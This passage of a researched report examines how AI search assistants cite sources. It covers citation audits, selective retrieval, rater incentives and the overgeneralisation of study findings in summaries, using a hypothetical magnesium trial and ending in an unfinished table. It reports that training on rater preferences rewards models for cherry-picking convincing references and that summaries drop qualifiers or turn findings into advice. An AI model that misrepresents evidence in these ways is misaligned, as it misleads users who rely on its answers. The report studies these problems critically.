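| Claims that their own citations don't fully support | 2 of 4, or 50% | Liu and colleagues |
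| Claims that no page cited in the answer supports | 1 of 4, or 25% | Xu and colleagues |
| Answers with at least one failure | 1 of 1, or 100% | Seo and colleagues, for whole answers |

Researchers sometimes confuse responses with individual statements when they cite each other's figures. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that many medical responses were not fully supported by their sources. Seo and colleagues put the figure at up to 90% of responses. Xu and colleagues seem to be describing the same result when they write that 50% to 90% of "response statements" lacked full support. That would be far worse, because a response with ten statements falls short of full support if just one of them is unsupported.

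Converting the units still wouldn't make the audits comparable, because their questions also differ. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, where an Overview may only have to repeat a score or a date. Seo and colleagues chose subjects where answers require expertise and companies have something to sell. The Tow Center tested whether tools could identify articles from excerpts, and the broadcasters asked about news, which changes quickly. The standard for failure also varies. The broadcasters counted a missing citation as a sourcing problem, but Seo and colleagues left answers without citations out of their rates.

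Comparisons within one audit are safer if the researchers treated each system alike, but they go out of date quickly. Seo and colleagues warn that their rankings could reverse within a quarter. The most recent answers in any of these audits date from April 2026, so none covers models released since then.

These rates also don't measure how often answers are wrong. In Oumi's February test, 9% of answers were wrong, so more than four in five of the answers without full support must have been right. A bad citation can still do harm when the answer is right. The woman may open the page, fail to find the claim and reject good advice, or spend ten minutes looking for evidence that isn't there. If this happens often, she has good reason to stop opening links, including those that would have exposed a mistake.

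## Can every citation be accurate and the answer still mislead?

Yes, because an answer can leave out the evidence against it. Suppose an assistant tells the woman that magnesium tablets help people sleep and accurately cites three favourable trials, but omits five that found no benefit. The answer misleads her even though every citation passes the tests of support and suitability.

Selective retrieval means fetching or citing an unrepresentative part of the available evidence. It can happen by accident or on purpose, for example when someone floods the web with pages that praise a product. Counterevidence is available evidence that weighs against the answer, such as the five other trials.

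### How five trials go missing

An answer can leave out counterevidence even when no step goes badly wrong. Suppose a friend has recommended magnesium, so the woman asks, "Why does magnesium help you sleep?" Her question assumes that it does. The assistant turns it into a search query such as "how magnesium improves sleep", and the search engine ranks pages that match those words higher. An article with that phrase in its headline will probably appear above the report of a trial that found no effect.

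The search returns twenty pages, and the system keeps the four passages that best match the query. Three describe favourable trials and one an unfavourable trial. The model has to explain why magnesium helps, and the fourth passage doesn't support that explanation, so the model writes its answer from the other three. The system links to the pages those three came from. Nothing in the answer shows that there was a fourth passage, or that four more unfavourable trials never reached the model.

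In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe an early OpenAI model that searched the web and cited what it found. They noticed that the model usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In a small test, they wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, with a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming version for each topic. For carrots, the neutral question was whether they help people see in the dark, and the affirming one was how many a person should eat to see in the dark.

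Questions that affirmed a belief seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, although the sample was too small to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether answers endorsed or rejected the belief, and more answers rejected the beliefs than endorsed them. A leading question may therefore make an answer less accurate without making it more likely to endorse the belief.

Even trivial changes to a query's wording can change the sources. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and compared the sources from ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chatbot models. They also made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as adding a question mark or changing "what is" to "what's". They scored the similarity of two source lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to sources near the top. For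 AI Overviews, the score was 0.69 when the same query was run twice and 0.49 after a cosmetic edit. For ordinary results, the scores were 0.86 and 0.74. A leading phrase can probably change the sources too, though the new ones wouldn't necessarily be more one-sided.

A leading query can still bring up pages from both sides. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) searched Google for pairs of opposite statements, such as that the sweetener aspartame is safe and that it is harmful, and many of the same pages came up for both. Even when the search finds counterevidence, the model can leave it out when choosing between passages that disagree.

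To test that choice, the researchers gave language models a question with one passage that supported "yes" and another that supported "no", then recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. They repeated this with many pairs, showing each pair in both orders, to calculate how often each passage won. When they then edited the passages, adding an opening sentence saying the text was about the question made a passage win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made the passage win less often.

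Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on how relevant a page looks and largely ignore features that people find important. The reliance on relevance is worrying, because a sentence announcing the topic can make a page look more relevant without adding evidence. Ignoring the other features is less clearly a fault. Another language model had added the references, so ignoring them may have been sensible. The passages also had no web addresses or dates, which would have helped the models judge the sources.

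The experiment used models from 2023 and required a yes-or-no answer, whereas a real assistant can report both sides. For GPT-4, unlike the other models, a passage's similarity to the question didn't strongly predict whether the model's answer agreed with it. Newer models may do better still.

Choosing one passage can also hide that two passages are about slightly different things. When Wan and colleagues asked whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one page warned about erythritol and another defended xylitol. An answer based on either page alone could cite it accurately and still mislead someone who uses the other sweetener.

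An answer can omit evidence for reasons unrelated to the question. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, although each appeared in both ordinary results and AI Overviews for at least 20 queries. Among them were Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect, which publish a great deal of medical research. All 21 block a crawler called Google-Extended, which is how a website tells Google not to use its content to train Gemini or support its answers. Some of their research is available elsewhere, but if a relevant trial report were only on one of these sites, a Gemini user would have no way of knowing that the model couldn't use it.

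### What three favourable pages are worth

How much three favourable pages prove depends on how the assistant chose them, which the woman can't learn by opening the links. Suppose she thinks, before asking, that magnesium has a 50% chance of working. To see how far the pages should change her mind, imagine 200 claims like this one, 100 true and 100 false. An assistant looks for three supporting pages for each claim and finds them for 95 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones.

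The woman has three supporting pages, so her claim is one of these 185. Since 95 of them are true, she should be about 51% confident that magnesium works. The pages should hardly change her confidence, because the assistant would probably have found three whether magnesium worked or not.

The figures are invented, but a false claim could plausibly have three supporting pages 90% of the time. Suppose magnesium does nothing, but each trial still has a 20% chance of finding a benefit through luck or poor design. If researchers have run 25 trials, there is about a 90% chance that at least three found a benefit.

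The woman may instead treat the three trials as independent evidence. Suppose a trial has a 60% chance of finding a benefit if magnesium works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A favourable result is then three times as likely if magnesium works, so each one triples the odds that it does. She started with even odds, so three favourable trials bring them to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

This would be correct if the assistant had picked three trials without regard to their results and all three had been favourable. If magnesium didn't work, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But when an assistant looks for favourable trials, finding three is not surprising.

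| What the woman has | How confident she should be |
|---|---|
| Three favourable trials, picked without regard to their results | 96% |
| Three favourable pages from a search for support | 51% |
| All eight trials, three favourable and five unfavourable | 46% |

The last row uses the same assumptions about trials. An unfavourable result is half as likely if magnesium works (40%) as if it doesn't (80%), so each one halves the odds that it works. Three favourable trials multiply the odds by 27 and five unfavourable ones divide them by 32, which leaves her slightly less confident than she was at the start.

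Checking the citations doesn't tell her which row she is in or change the 51%, which already assumes that all three pages exist and support the claim. She would learn more if the assistant told her it had looked for three supporting pages and failed to find them. The search would fail for five of the true claims and ten of the false ones, so her confidence should drop to about 33%. But an assistant that found only two pages might cite those without mentioning that it had looked for more.

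Opening a cited page can still reveal an omission by luck, because a good trial report usually discusses earlier trials. Wan and colleagues' collection includes a Reuters article that they classified as evidence against a link between aspartame and cancer. The article also mentions a French study of 100,000 adults in which people who consumed more artificial sweeteners had a slightly higher risk of cancer, so someone who read all of it would learn about evidence on the other side. But the woman can't count on her three cited pages to mention the five unfavourable trials.

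This doesn't show that real readers reach 96%. The experiments on citations and trust compared answers with and without links, but they didn't measure how much people's beliefs change when they see only one side of the evidence. Many readers may give three links little weight, especially if they know how easy it is to find three pages that support almost any claim.

### When several citations lead back to one source

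Three pages are also not independent evidence if they all repeat the same source. If the woman's three links lead to articles about a single trial, they count as one piece of evidence. Even if the assistant picked the articles fairly, she should be 75% confident, not 96%.

AI-written pages probably make this more common, because a language model can turn one article into several in minutes. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes a search engine specialist who asked Perplexity for news about her field. The answer included a September 2025 update to Google's ranking system that never happened, and cited two AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. She suspects that an AI system made up the update in one article and other sites' AI systems copied it. An ordinary reader who opened both links would have found two websites that agreed.

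The specialist then published a fake article of her own, about an update that Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews were repeating the claim, although hers was the only site making it. Google told the BBC, which had reported a similar experiment, that lower-quality results can occur when there is little information on a subject. That explanation fits the fake update, but it wouldn't explain a one-sided answer about magnesium, which many pages cover.

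In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to find out how often the assistants cite AI-written pages. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged about 16% of those pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

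The true share may be higher. In a test on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, Pangram missed 31.4%, assuming all the articles were AI-written. It flagged none of 200 texts that people wrote before ChatGPT came out, so false alarms seem to be rare. However, some flagged pages came from an official archive of medical research, where an author may have used AI only to tidy the English.

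The 16% doesn't show how many citations are duplicates, because Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the pages were accurate or trace where they got their information. A careful AI-written summary of eight trials would be a better source than a human blogger's account of one. Human writers also copy each other, and news sites often publish versions of the same press release.

### Do people ask an AI more one-sided questions?

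Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people ask more leading questions when they use AI. Each of the 115 American participants searched for information on universal healthcare, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief, then wrote a short essay. One group used an ordinary search page, another a chatbot without references, and a third the same chatbot with clickable references. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same documents, roughly balanced between supporting and opposing views.

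The researchers classified each query by whether it favoured the person's existing opinion, then subtracted the percentage of opposing queries from the percentage of agreeing ones. Someone who made three agreeing queries and two opposing ones would score 20%. The average was 1.46% for the search page, 15.00% for the chatbot without references and 16.15% for the chatbot with references. People made only three or four queries each, so the chatbot averages amount to about one extra agreeing query for every two people.

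The difference may arise because people tended to write longer and more opinionated sentences to the chatbot than in the search box. References didn't change how one-sided the queries were, so the prospect of checking sources didn't seem to make people ask more balanced questions.

The one-sided queries didn't make the essays more one-sided. In all three groups, the share of sentences supporting the writer's existing view exceeded the share opposing it by about 35 percentage points. Self-reported opinions didn't shift significantly either. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's balanced answers may have offset the one-sided queries, so a leading question needn't produce a misleading answer. But when participants later read one article on each side of the issue, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than search users for the article that matched their existing view. On a five-point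 scale, the gap in agreement between the two articles was 1.79 and 1.89 for the chatbot groups and 0.80 for the search group.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people a chatbot that agreed with them and others one that disagreed. The agreeing chatbot searched only documents that were neutral or on the user's side, and it had instructions to lean the same way. The comparison group was the chatbot users from the first experiment, whose chatbot was neutral, for a total of 223 people. The balance of agreeing queries was 42.92% for people with an agreeing chatbot, compared with 15.57% for those with a neutral one. One-sided answers seem to encourage one-sided questions, which could make the next answers even more one-sided.

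People whose chatbot agreed with them hardly noticed its bias. On a scale where 3 meant neutral, they rated it 3.28, not significantly different from the 3.05 for the neutral chatbot. Those whose chatbot opposed their views noticed the bias and rated it 2.64. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that readers overlook missing counterevidence, but the agreeing chatbot also slanted its wording, so readers could have noticed that as well as the missing documents. If the woman already believes in magnesium, an answer that leaves out unfavourable trials may seem fair to her.

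### Taking a side on debate questions

AI Overviews often take a side on controversial questions. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions in their set, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Of the AI Overviews that appeared for these questions, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no. Only 5.6% of Gemini's answers did, so combining a language model with a search engine doesn't inevitably produce answers that take a side.

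An Overview that opens with "yes" may still present counterevidence later. Opening with "yes" isn't always a fault, either. One of the questions was whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and many people would think worse of an answer that refused to say yes. A better test, which Grossman and colleagues didn't attempt, would compare each answer with the full range of available evidence and arguments.

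### What raters reward

Training can encourage selective citation even if nobody intends it. OpenAI had people rate pairs of answers from its web-searching model, then used the ratings to train the model to write answers people would prefer. Checking whether every statement was true would have taken too long and led to many disagreements, so raters relied on the references the model had collected. Nakano and colleagues point out that this gives the model an incentive to "cherry-pick references" that raters will find convincing, even if they don't reflect the evidence fairly.

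Suppose the model writes two answers about magnesium. One cites the three favourable trials and concludes that the tablets work, while the other cites all eight trials and concludes that the tablets probably don't do much. A rater who sees both answers may realise that the first leaves out trials and prefer the second. But if the model never fetches the unfavourable trials, both answers will cite only favourable ones. The rater will then choose the clearer or better supported answer, and training will reward a misleading answer even though the rater has done nothing wrong.

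The effect grows when a system writes many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The strongest version of OpenAI's model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict raters' preferences, chose one. Suppose one answer in twenty omits the counterevidence, and the second model always scores such answers highest. At least one of the 64 will omit it about 96% of the time, so about 96% of the answers people see will omit it.

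*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) gives figures on how far support can diverge from truth. The researchers tested GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed up its answers with quotations from web pages, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common falsehoods. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, using a list of known correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative.

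In one case, the model answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true but accepted them because the quotation matched. The questions are deliberately tricky, so the gap would probably be much smaller for ordinary questions.

The example also shows a problem with requiring a quotation for every answer. Red Bull doesn't give you wings, but hardly anyone has written this down, so there may be nothing to quote. Something similar can happen in medicine, because researchers are less likely to publish trials that find no effect. Even an assistant that searches fairly may find three favourable trials and none of the unfavourable ones.

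Neither paper measured how often a model picks favourable evidence. Nakano and colleagues saw "early signs" of this problem in their model's tendency to accept the assumptions in questions, and they expected it to get worse as models became more capable. Their warning is several years old, and companies may have since changed what their raters see.

### Don't search engines and human writers select too?

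Every source of information leaves things out, so an assistant's selection matters most if it is worse, or harder to notice, than that of the alternatives. Ordinary search is far from neutral. Grossman and colleagues found that its top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview, though popular sites aren't necessarily fairer.

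Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews had only about three sources in common, out of roughly nine each. The ordinary results were even less similar to Bing's, scoring 0.14 on the researchers' similarity scale compared with 0.23 for AI Overviews, although the Bing comparison used only 100 queries. Low overlap doesn't show that either set of sources is one-sided, because two different sets could both be balanced.

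People also select what they read when they use ordinary search. In the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, search users opened an average of 4.48 articles that matched their views and 3.28 that didn't, so about 58% of the articles they opened matched their views. Across the two chatbot groups, people spent about 60% of their reading time on answers that matched their views. Clicks and reading time are different measures, but these figures give no reason to think that the chatbot users read much more selectively.

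An assistant could even reduce this kind of selection by summarising pages that the reader would not have opened. In that experiment, the chatbot groups' essays were no more one-sided than the search group's. But the researchers had balanced the documents and instructed the chatbot to be neutral, and users of commercial assistants have no guarantee of either.

One clear advantage of ordinary search is that the reader can see some of what she doesn't open. If the woman scans a page of results about magnesium, she may notice a headline about a trial that found no benefit, even if she clicks on something else. A chatbot's answer usually shows only the sources it cites. AI Overviews fall in between, since the ordinary results are still further down the page.

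The comparison with human writers is harder, because none of these studies gave people and assistants the same evidence and recorded what each left out. Some human writers would surely do worse. A blogger for a supplement company has a reason to ignore unfavourable trials, and a journalist in a hurry may read only the first trial she finds. By contrast, a systematic review is an attempt to find every relevant study on a question. It lists the searches used and the reasons for excluding some of the results, so a reader can find out what happened to the five unfavourable trials. The woman can't do this with her three links, because the answer doesn't show what the assistant searched for or how many other trials it found.

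## What is lost when complex material becomes a short cited summary?

An assistant can mislead by leaving out unfavourable trials or parts of a single trial. A trial report runs to thousands of words, and an answer may summarise it in one sentence. That sentence may omit details that limit the finding, such as who took part and how uncertain the result is.

### One finding, shortened four times

Suppose the woman asking about magnesium gets an answer based on another hypothetical trial. The researchers recruited 120 people over 65 with insomnia and gave half of them magnesium and half a placebo. Forty people dropped out. If the people magnesium didn't help were the most likely to quit, the results from those who stayed would make it look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore wrote that magnesium "was associated with" falling asleep faster, not that it caused this.

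The table starts with their conclusion and removes one detail at a time. Every version could carry the same link.

| What is dropped | What is left | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Among people over 65 with insomnia, taking 320 mg of magnesium nightly for eight weeks was associated with falling asleep 12 minutes sooner than taking a placebo (95% confidence interval: 1 to 23 minutes). A larger trial is needed before doctors recommend it. | |
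| The population | Taking 320 mg of magnesium nightly for eight weeks was associated with falling asleep 12 minutes sooner than taking a placebo (95% confidence interval: 1 to 23 minutes). A larger trial is needed before doctors recommend it. | Wider scope |
| The dose | Taking magnesium is associated with falling asleep 12 minutes sooner than taking a placebo (95% confidence interval: 1 to 23 minutes). A larger trial is needed before doctors recommend it. | Past tense to present |
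| The uncertainty interval | Magnesium helps people fall asleep 12 minutes sooner. A larger trial is needed before doctors recommend it. | Association to cause |
| The authors' caveat | Magnesium helps you fall asleep 12 minutes sooner, so take it before bed. | Finding to advice |

Each change makes the next one easier. The past tense suits a result about a particular group taking a particular dose, but it sounds odd once those details are gone, so the writer tends to switch to the present. The interval shows that the data are compatible with a benefit of anywhere from one minute to 23. Without it, 12 minutes looks like a fixed property of the tablets, and "helps" seems a fair description. Once the caveat is gone too, nothing discourages the writer from giving advice.

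The woman may be 30, and her tablets may contain 100 mg, but the last version gives her no reason to think either fact matters.

### How often models broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether language models generalise the conclusions of studies when summarising them. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of 200 abstracts from science and medical journals. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category instead of the people or things studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

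Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. Such conclusions were more common in the summaries, and for most models they became even more common when the researchers told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Who wrote the text | Generalised conclusions, plain request | Generalised conclusions, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| The studies' authors | 20 of 100 | |
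| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Across the models that got both requests, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but didn't test, that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. A reader who asks an assistant to be accurate can't assume that it will keep the qualifiers.

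Some of the paper's comparisons sound larger than they are because they use odds rather than probabilities. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 as for the original abstracts. In the table, Llama 3.3 produced 89 generalised conclusions and the original abstracts contained 20, so it produced about four and a half times as many.

They also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with the human-written ones in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise research for other experts. The AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but this is again a ratio of odds. If 30% of the human summaries had generalised (an invented figure), about 68% of the AI summaries would have done so, a little over twice as many. The human summaries didn't generalise significantly more than the articles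 themselves.

This is still a large difference, but the comparison was hard on the models. The *Journal Watch* experts have less reason to exaggerate than writers in university press offices do. The comparison also left out Anthropic's Claude models, which stayed closest to the originals in the tests on abstracts, and used AI summaries only from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently. Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to generalise more, but the trend wasn't steady. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo generalised in 50 of the 100 medical summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and the later ChatGPT-4.5 in 41.

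### Which changes were common?

The overall rates of overgeneralisation may largely reflect changes in verb tense. For four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also counted each type of change separately. In all eight combinations of model and request, the number of summaries they classed as overgeneralised equals the number that changed from past to present tense.

A change of tense is often a small matter. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense extends the result beyond the people in the study, but readers want to know what a finding means for them now, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge. They also propose that developers make their systems summarise studies in the past tense. This would improve a model's score,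 but it wouldn't restore a dose that the summary left out.

Widening the scope is more worrying, and it was about as common. Between 6.5% and 26.5% of the older models' summaries generalized from a specific group to a whole category, depending on the model and request. Turning a description into a recommendation was much rarer, occurring in at most 5% of summaries. Slightly more turned a recommendation into a description. The last step in the magnesium example therefore seems to be the least typical, at least for those models.

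One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples turns an association into a cause, a type of change they didn't count. A study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. The researchers list this as a change of tense, but the change of verb matters more, because women who exercise may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their risk.

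Another summary, generated by Llama 3.3, described the drug dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The study's conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. The summary left out the dose, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added "safe", which wasn't in the study's conclusion.

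### When a summary changes the tone

Shortening a text can also change how favourable it sounds. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.4% of cases.

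UC San Diego's own article, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, rounds this to 26.5% and describes it as the share of reviews whose sentiment changed. But the figure is an average across reviews and interviews. The results for individual models, which Alessa and colleagues shared with the paper's reviewers or published in an earlier version, work out to about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews.

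Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In a test on 500 Amazon reviews, the labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If the model mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would seem to change even if every summary were perfect. The real share is probably smaller, because when a review is hard to label, its summary will often be hard to label in the same way. But three of the four models in the earlier version changed the label of only 14.5% to 16% of reviews, so labelling errors could account for many of those changes.

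A real change of tone isn't always a fault either. The earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, includes a review of a Samsung tablet by a customer who first calls it fun and useful, then complains about the storage and finally returns it. The labelling model rated the review neutral and the summary negative. Yet the summary mentions what the customer liked, what went wrong and the return, which is a reasonable account of a disappointed customer's opinion.

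### Does a changed tone affect decisions?

In one study, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries chose the product about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, and were willing to pay 4.5% more.

The researchers deliberately picked summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so these figures don't describe AI summaries in general. But the experiment is good evidence that a misleadingly positive summary can change what people choose. The effect is strikingly large, even though it isn't surprising that people prefer a product when they read praise instead of criticism.

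In the earlier version, only about 4% of review summaries became more positive in this way, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. If those 4% raised purchases by 32 percentage points and the rest had no effect, the average rise would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that made good reviews sound lukewarm might cancel out that rise.

According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. If so, the 52% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, and neither percentage measures how many shoppers would buy the product in a shop.

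The study's own publicity shows how easily a qualifier gets lost. In the published abstract, Alessa and colleagues write that people are "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading an AI summary, without mentioning how they chose the summaries. The increase is actually 32 percentage points, from 52% to 84%, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely. UC San Diego's article opens with the same general claim and explains the selection several paragraphs later. Live Science's headline, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, is broader still, and the article describes the original reviews as very positive or very negative, which doesn't match the researchers' account.

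A result about selected summaries thus became a general statement in the present tense, much like the magnesium finding.

### Do readers notice how certain an answer is?

Qualifiers help readers decide how much confidence to place in an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge this from wording alone. Across its experiments, 301 participants read quiz and exam answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, then estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

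For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models assigned a higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

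In some of the experiments, each participant saw a mix of long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones and bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Making a summary longer may therefore increase readers' confidence without improving their understanding.

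People gave much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In these cases, people judged the answers more accurately, though still less accurately than the models did. But they didn't choose more correct answers themselves on the multiple-choice questions, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when the model was unsure.

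The models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence was often low, so people's overconfidence may be smaller in everyday use. The experiment also concerned a model's uncertainty about its own answer, which is different from a scientist's uncertainty about a finding. An assistant could be correctly almost certain that the magnesium report contains the figure of 12 minutes, even though the trial is weak evidence. If it then said "I am sure", readers could be misled about how well the tablets work. But if readers respond this strongly to a few words about certainty, removing a scientist's caveat probably makes them more confident too.

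### Why a quick look at the source may not help

Suppose the woman doubts the last version of the magnesium sentence and opens the link. She finds a report in a medical journal about magnesium and sleep, searches for "12 minutes" and sees it in the results. The topic and the number both match, so she closes the page, more confident than before.

A reader who checks each claim in a summary against its source can still miss a qualifier that the summary left out. She can detect an invented court case by searching for it and finding nothing, but she can't search for a qualifier she doesn't know is missing. To notice the omission, she would have to ask who took part in the study, what dose they took and how many dropped out, and the answers may be scattered across the report.

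Reading only the abstract might not reveal the problem either. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 108 of the 200 original abstracts had generalised conclusions, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals. Some of those conclusions may have been justified, since Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess the evidence behind them. But if an abstract overstates the study's finding, a reader who checks the answer against it will find that the two agree.

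Audits can also miss this kind of error. Seo and colleagues counted a citation as supporting an answer even when the source made the claim more cautiously than the answer did.

### Is a short summary better than none?

Most people who read a short summary would not otherwise read the full report. People open about 1% of the sources cited in AI Overviews. At that rate, about ten in a thousand readers would open the trial report, and some of them would struggle with the statistics. Without the summary, the rest might have read a supplement company's blog or nothing at all. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general statements can make science easier to understand and that many are justified.

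Summaries also let people consult more sources. Alessa and colleagues told their paper's reviewers that the product reviews in their study averaged about 2,180 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 1,600 words. Many people who would read ten summaries before buying a radio would not read ten reviews of that length.

None of the three teams measured whether a lossy summary leaves people better informed than they would be without it. Peters and Chin-Yee compared texts, Alessa and colleagues compared readers of summaries with readers of originals, and everyone in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments saw the model's answers. To measure this, researchers would need to compare people who read a summary with similar people who had read nothing or had found their own information.

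The harm from an omission also depends on the reader. If the answer leaves out that the trial was on people over 65, a 70-year-old with insomnia loses little, but a 30-year-old may spend money on tablets that nobody has tested on people her age. She can't tell from the answer that it left out something relevant to her.

Much of this loss is avoidable even in a very short answer. The last version of the magnesium sentence has 13 words. A 17-word version restores the population, the past tense and the uncertainty, and removes the causal claim and the advice: "In one small trial, over-65s taking magnesium fell asleep roughly 12 minutes sooner, give or take 11." It still omits the dose, which matters if her tablets contain 100 mg.

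## Which interface designs help readers check?

Showing the relevant passage beside each claim is the most promising design tested, because it makes checking faster without making it noticeably less accurate. Other designs save time or lower trust, but there is less evidence that they help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. None of these designs reliably reveals evidence that the assistant left out.

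### What assistants do now

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined 1,517 references that nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, gave when answering 30 questions in July 2025. All nine put references in the text of the answer and let readers click through to the source. Six also used a sidebar, five used a footer, and seven showed a preview when the reader hovered over a reference.

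Claude gave exactly 10 references every time, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1. The researchers also asked each question five more times in fresh chats to see whether the number stayed the same. DeepSeek was the least consistent, though it still scored 0.81 on a measure where anything above 0.70 is usually acceptable. But an assistant could cite the same number of pages each time and change which pages it cites, and the sources in Google's AI Overviews do change when somebody repeats the same search.

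In a small test, 12 students used the assistants and judged the accuracy of the answers. They seldom hovered over or clicked the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

### Moving the sources into view

Readers may ignore sources because they are out of sight. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested different ways of showing them. In the study, 394 Americans used a chatbot to research a contested issue, such as universal healthcare, and write a short essay. One group had to open a list to see the sources' details, and another saw a card when they hovered over a citation. A third saw all the cards at the end of each response, and a fourth saw them in a sidebar, level with the matching citations. A fifth group saw no sources.

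People hovered over sources about 25 times each when the source cards were always visible, compared with about four or five times when the cards appeared on hover or the sources were in a list that people had to open. Some of this was probably accidental, since a mouse is more likely to cross a large card than a small citation number. Clicks were rare in every layout, ranging from 0.32 per person with hover cards to 0.85 with the list, over conversations of four or more turns. A preview may satisfy some readers who would otherwise have opened the page.

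He and Liu also report that the sidebar made people agree more with the claim they were researching. If so, a layout meant to encourage scrutiny could make an answer more persuasive. But the evidence is thin. Only this one of the eight estimates for agreement was statistically significant, and if layout had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one significant result. The estimate also seems to apply to a conversation with no citations, and the fitted effect shrinks with each citation, reaching zero at around 30.

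The experiment didn't measure whether anybody caught an error, so it can't show which layout is best for checking.

### Less trust or better judgement?

An interface can reduce overreliance just by making readers distrust everything. Suppose the woman asking about magnesium gets 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. With ordinary links, she accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The table compares two invented designs. One puts a stern warning above every answer, and the other puts a quoted passage beside every claim.

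| | Wrong answers she adopts (of 20) | Right answers she adopts (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
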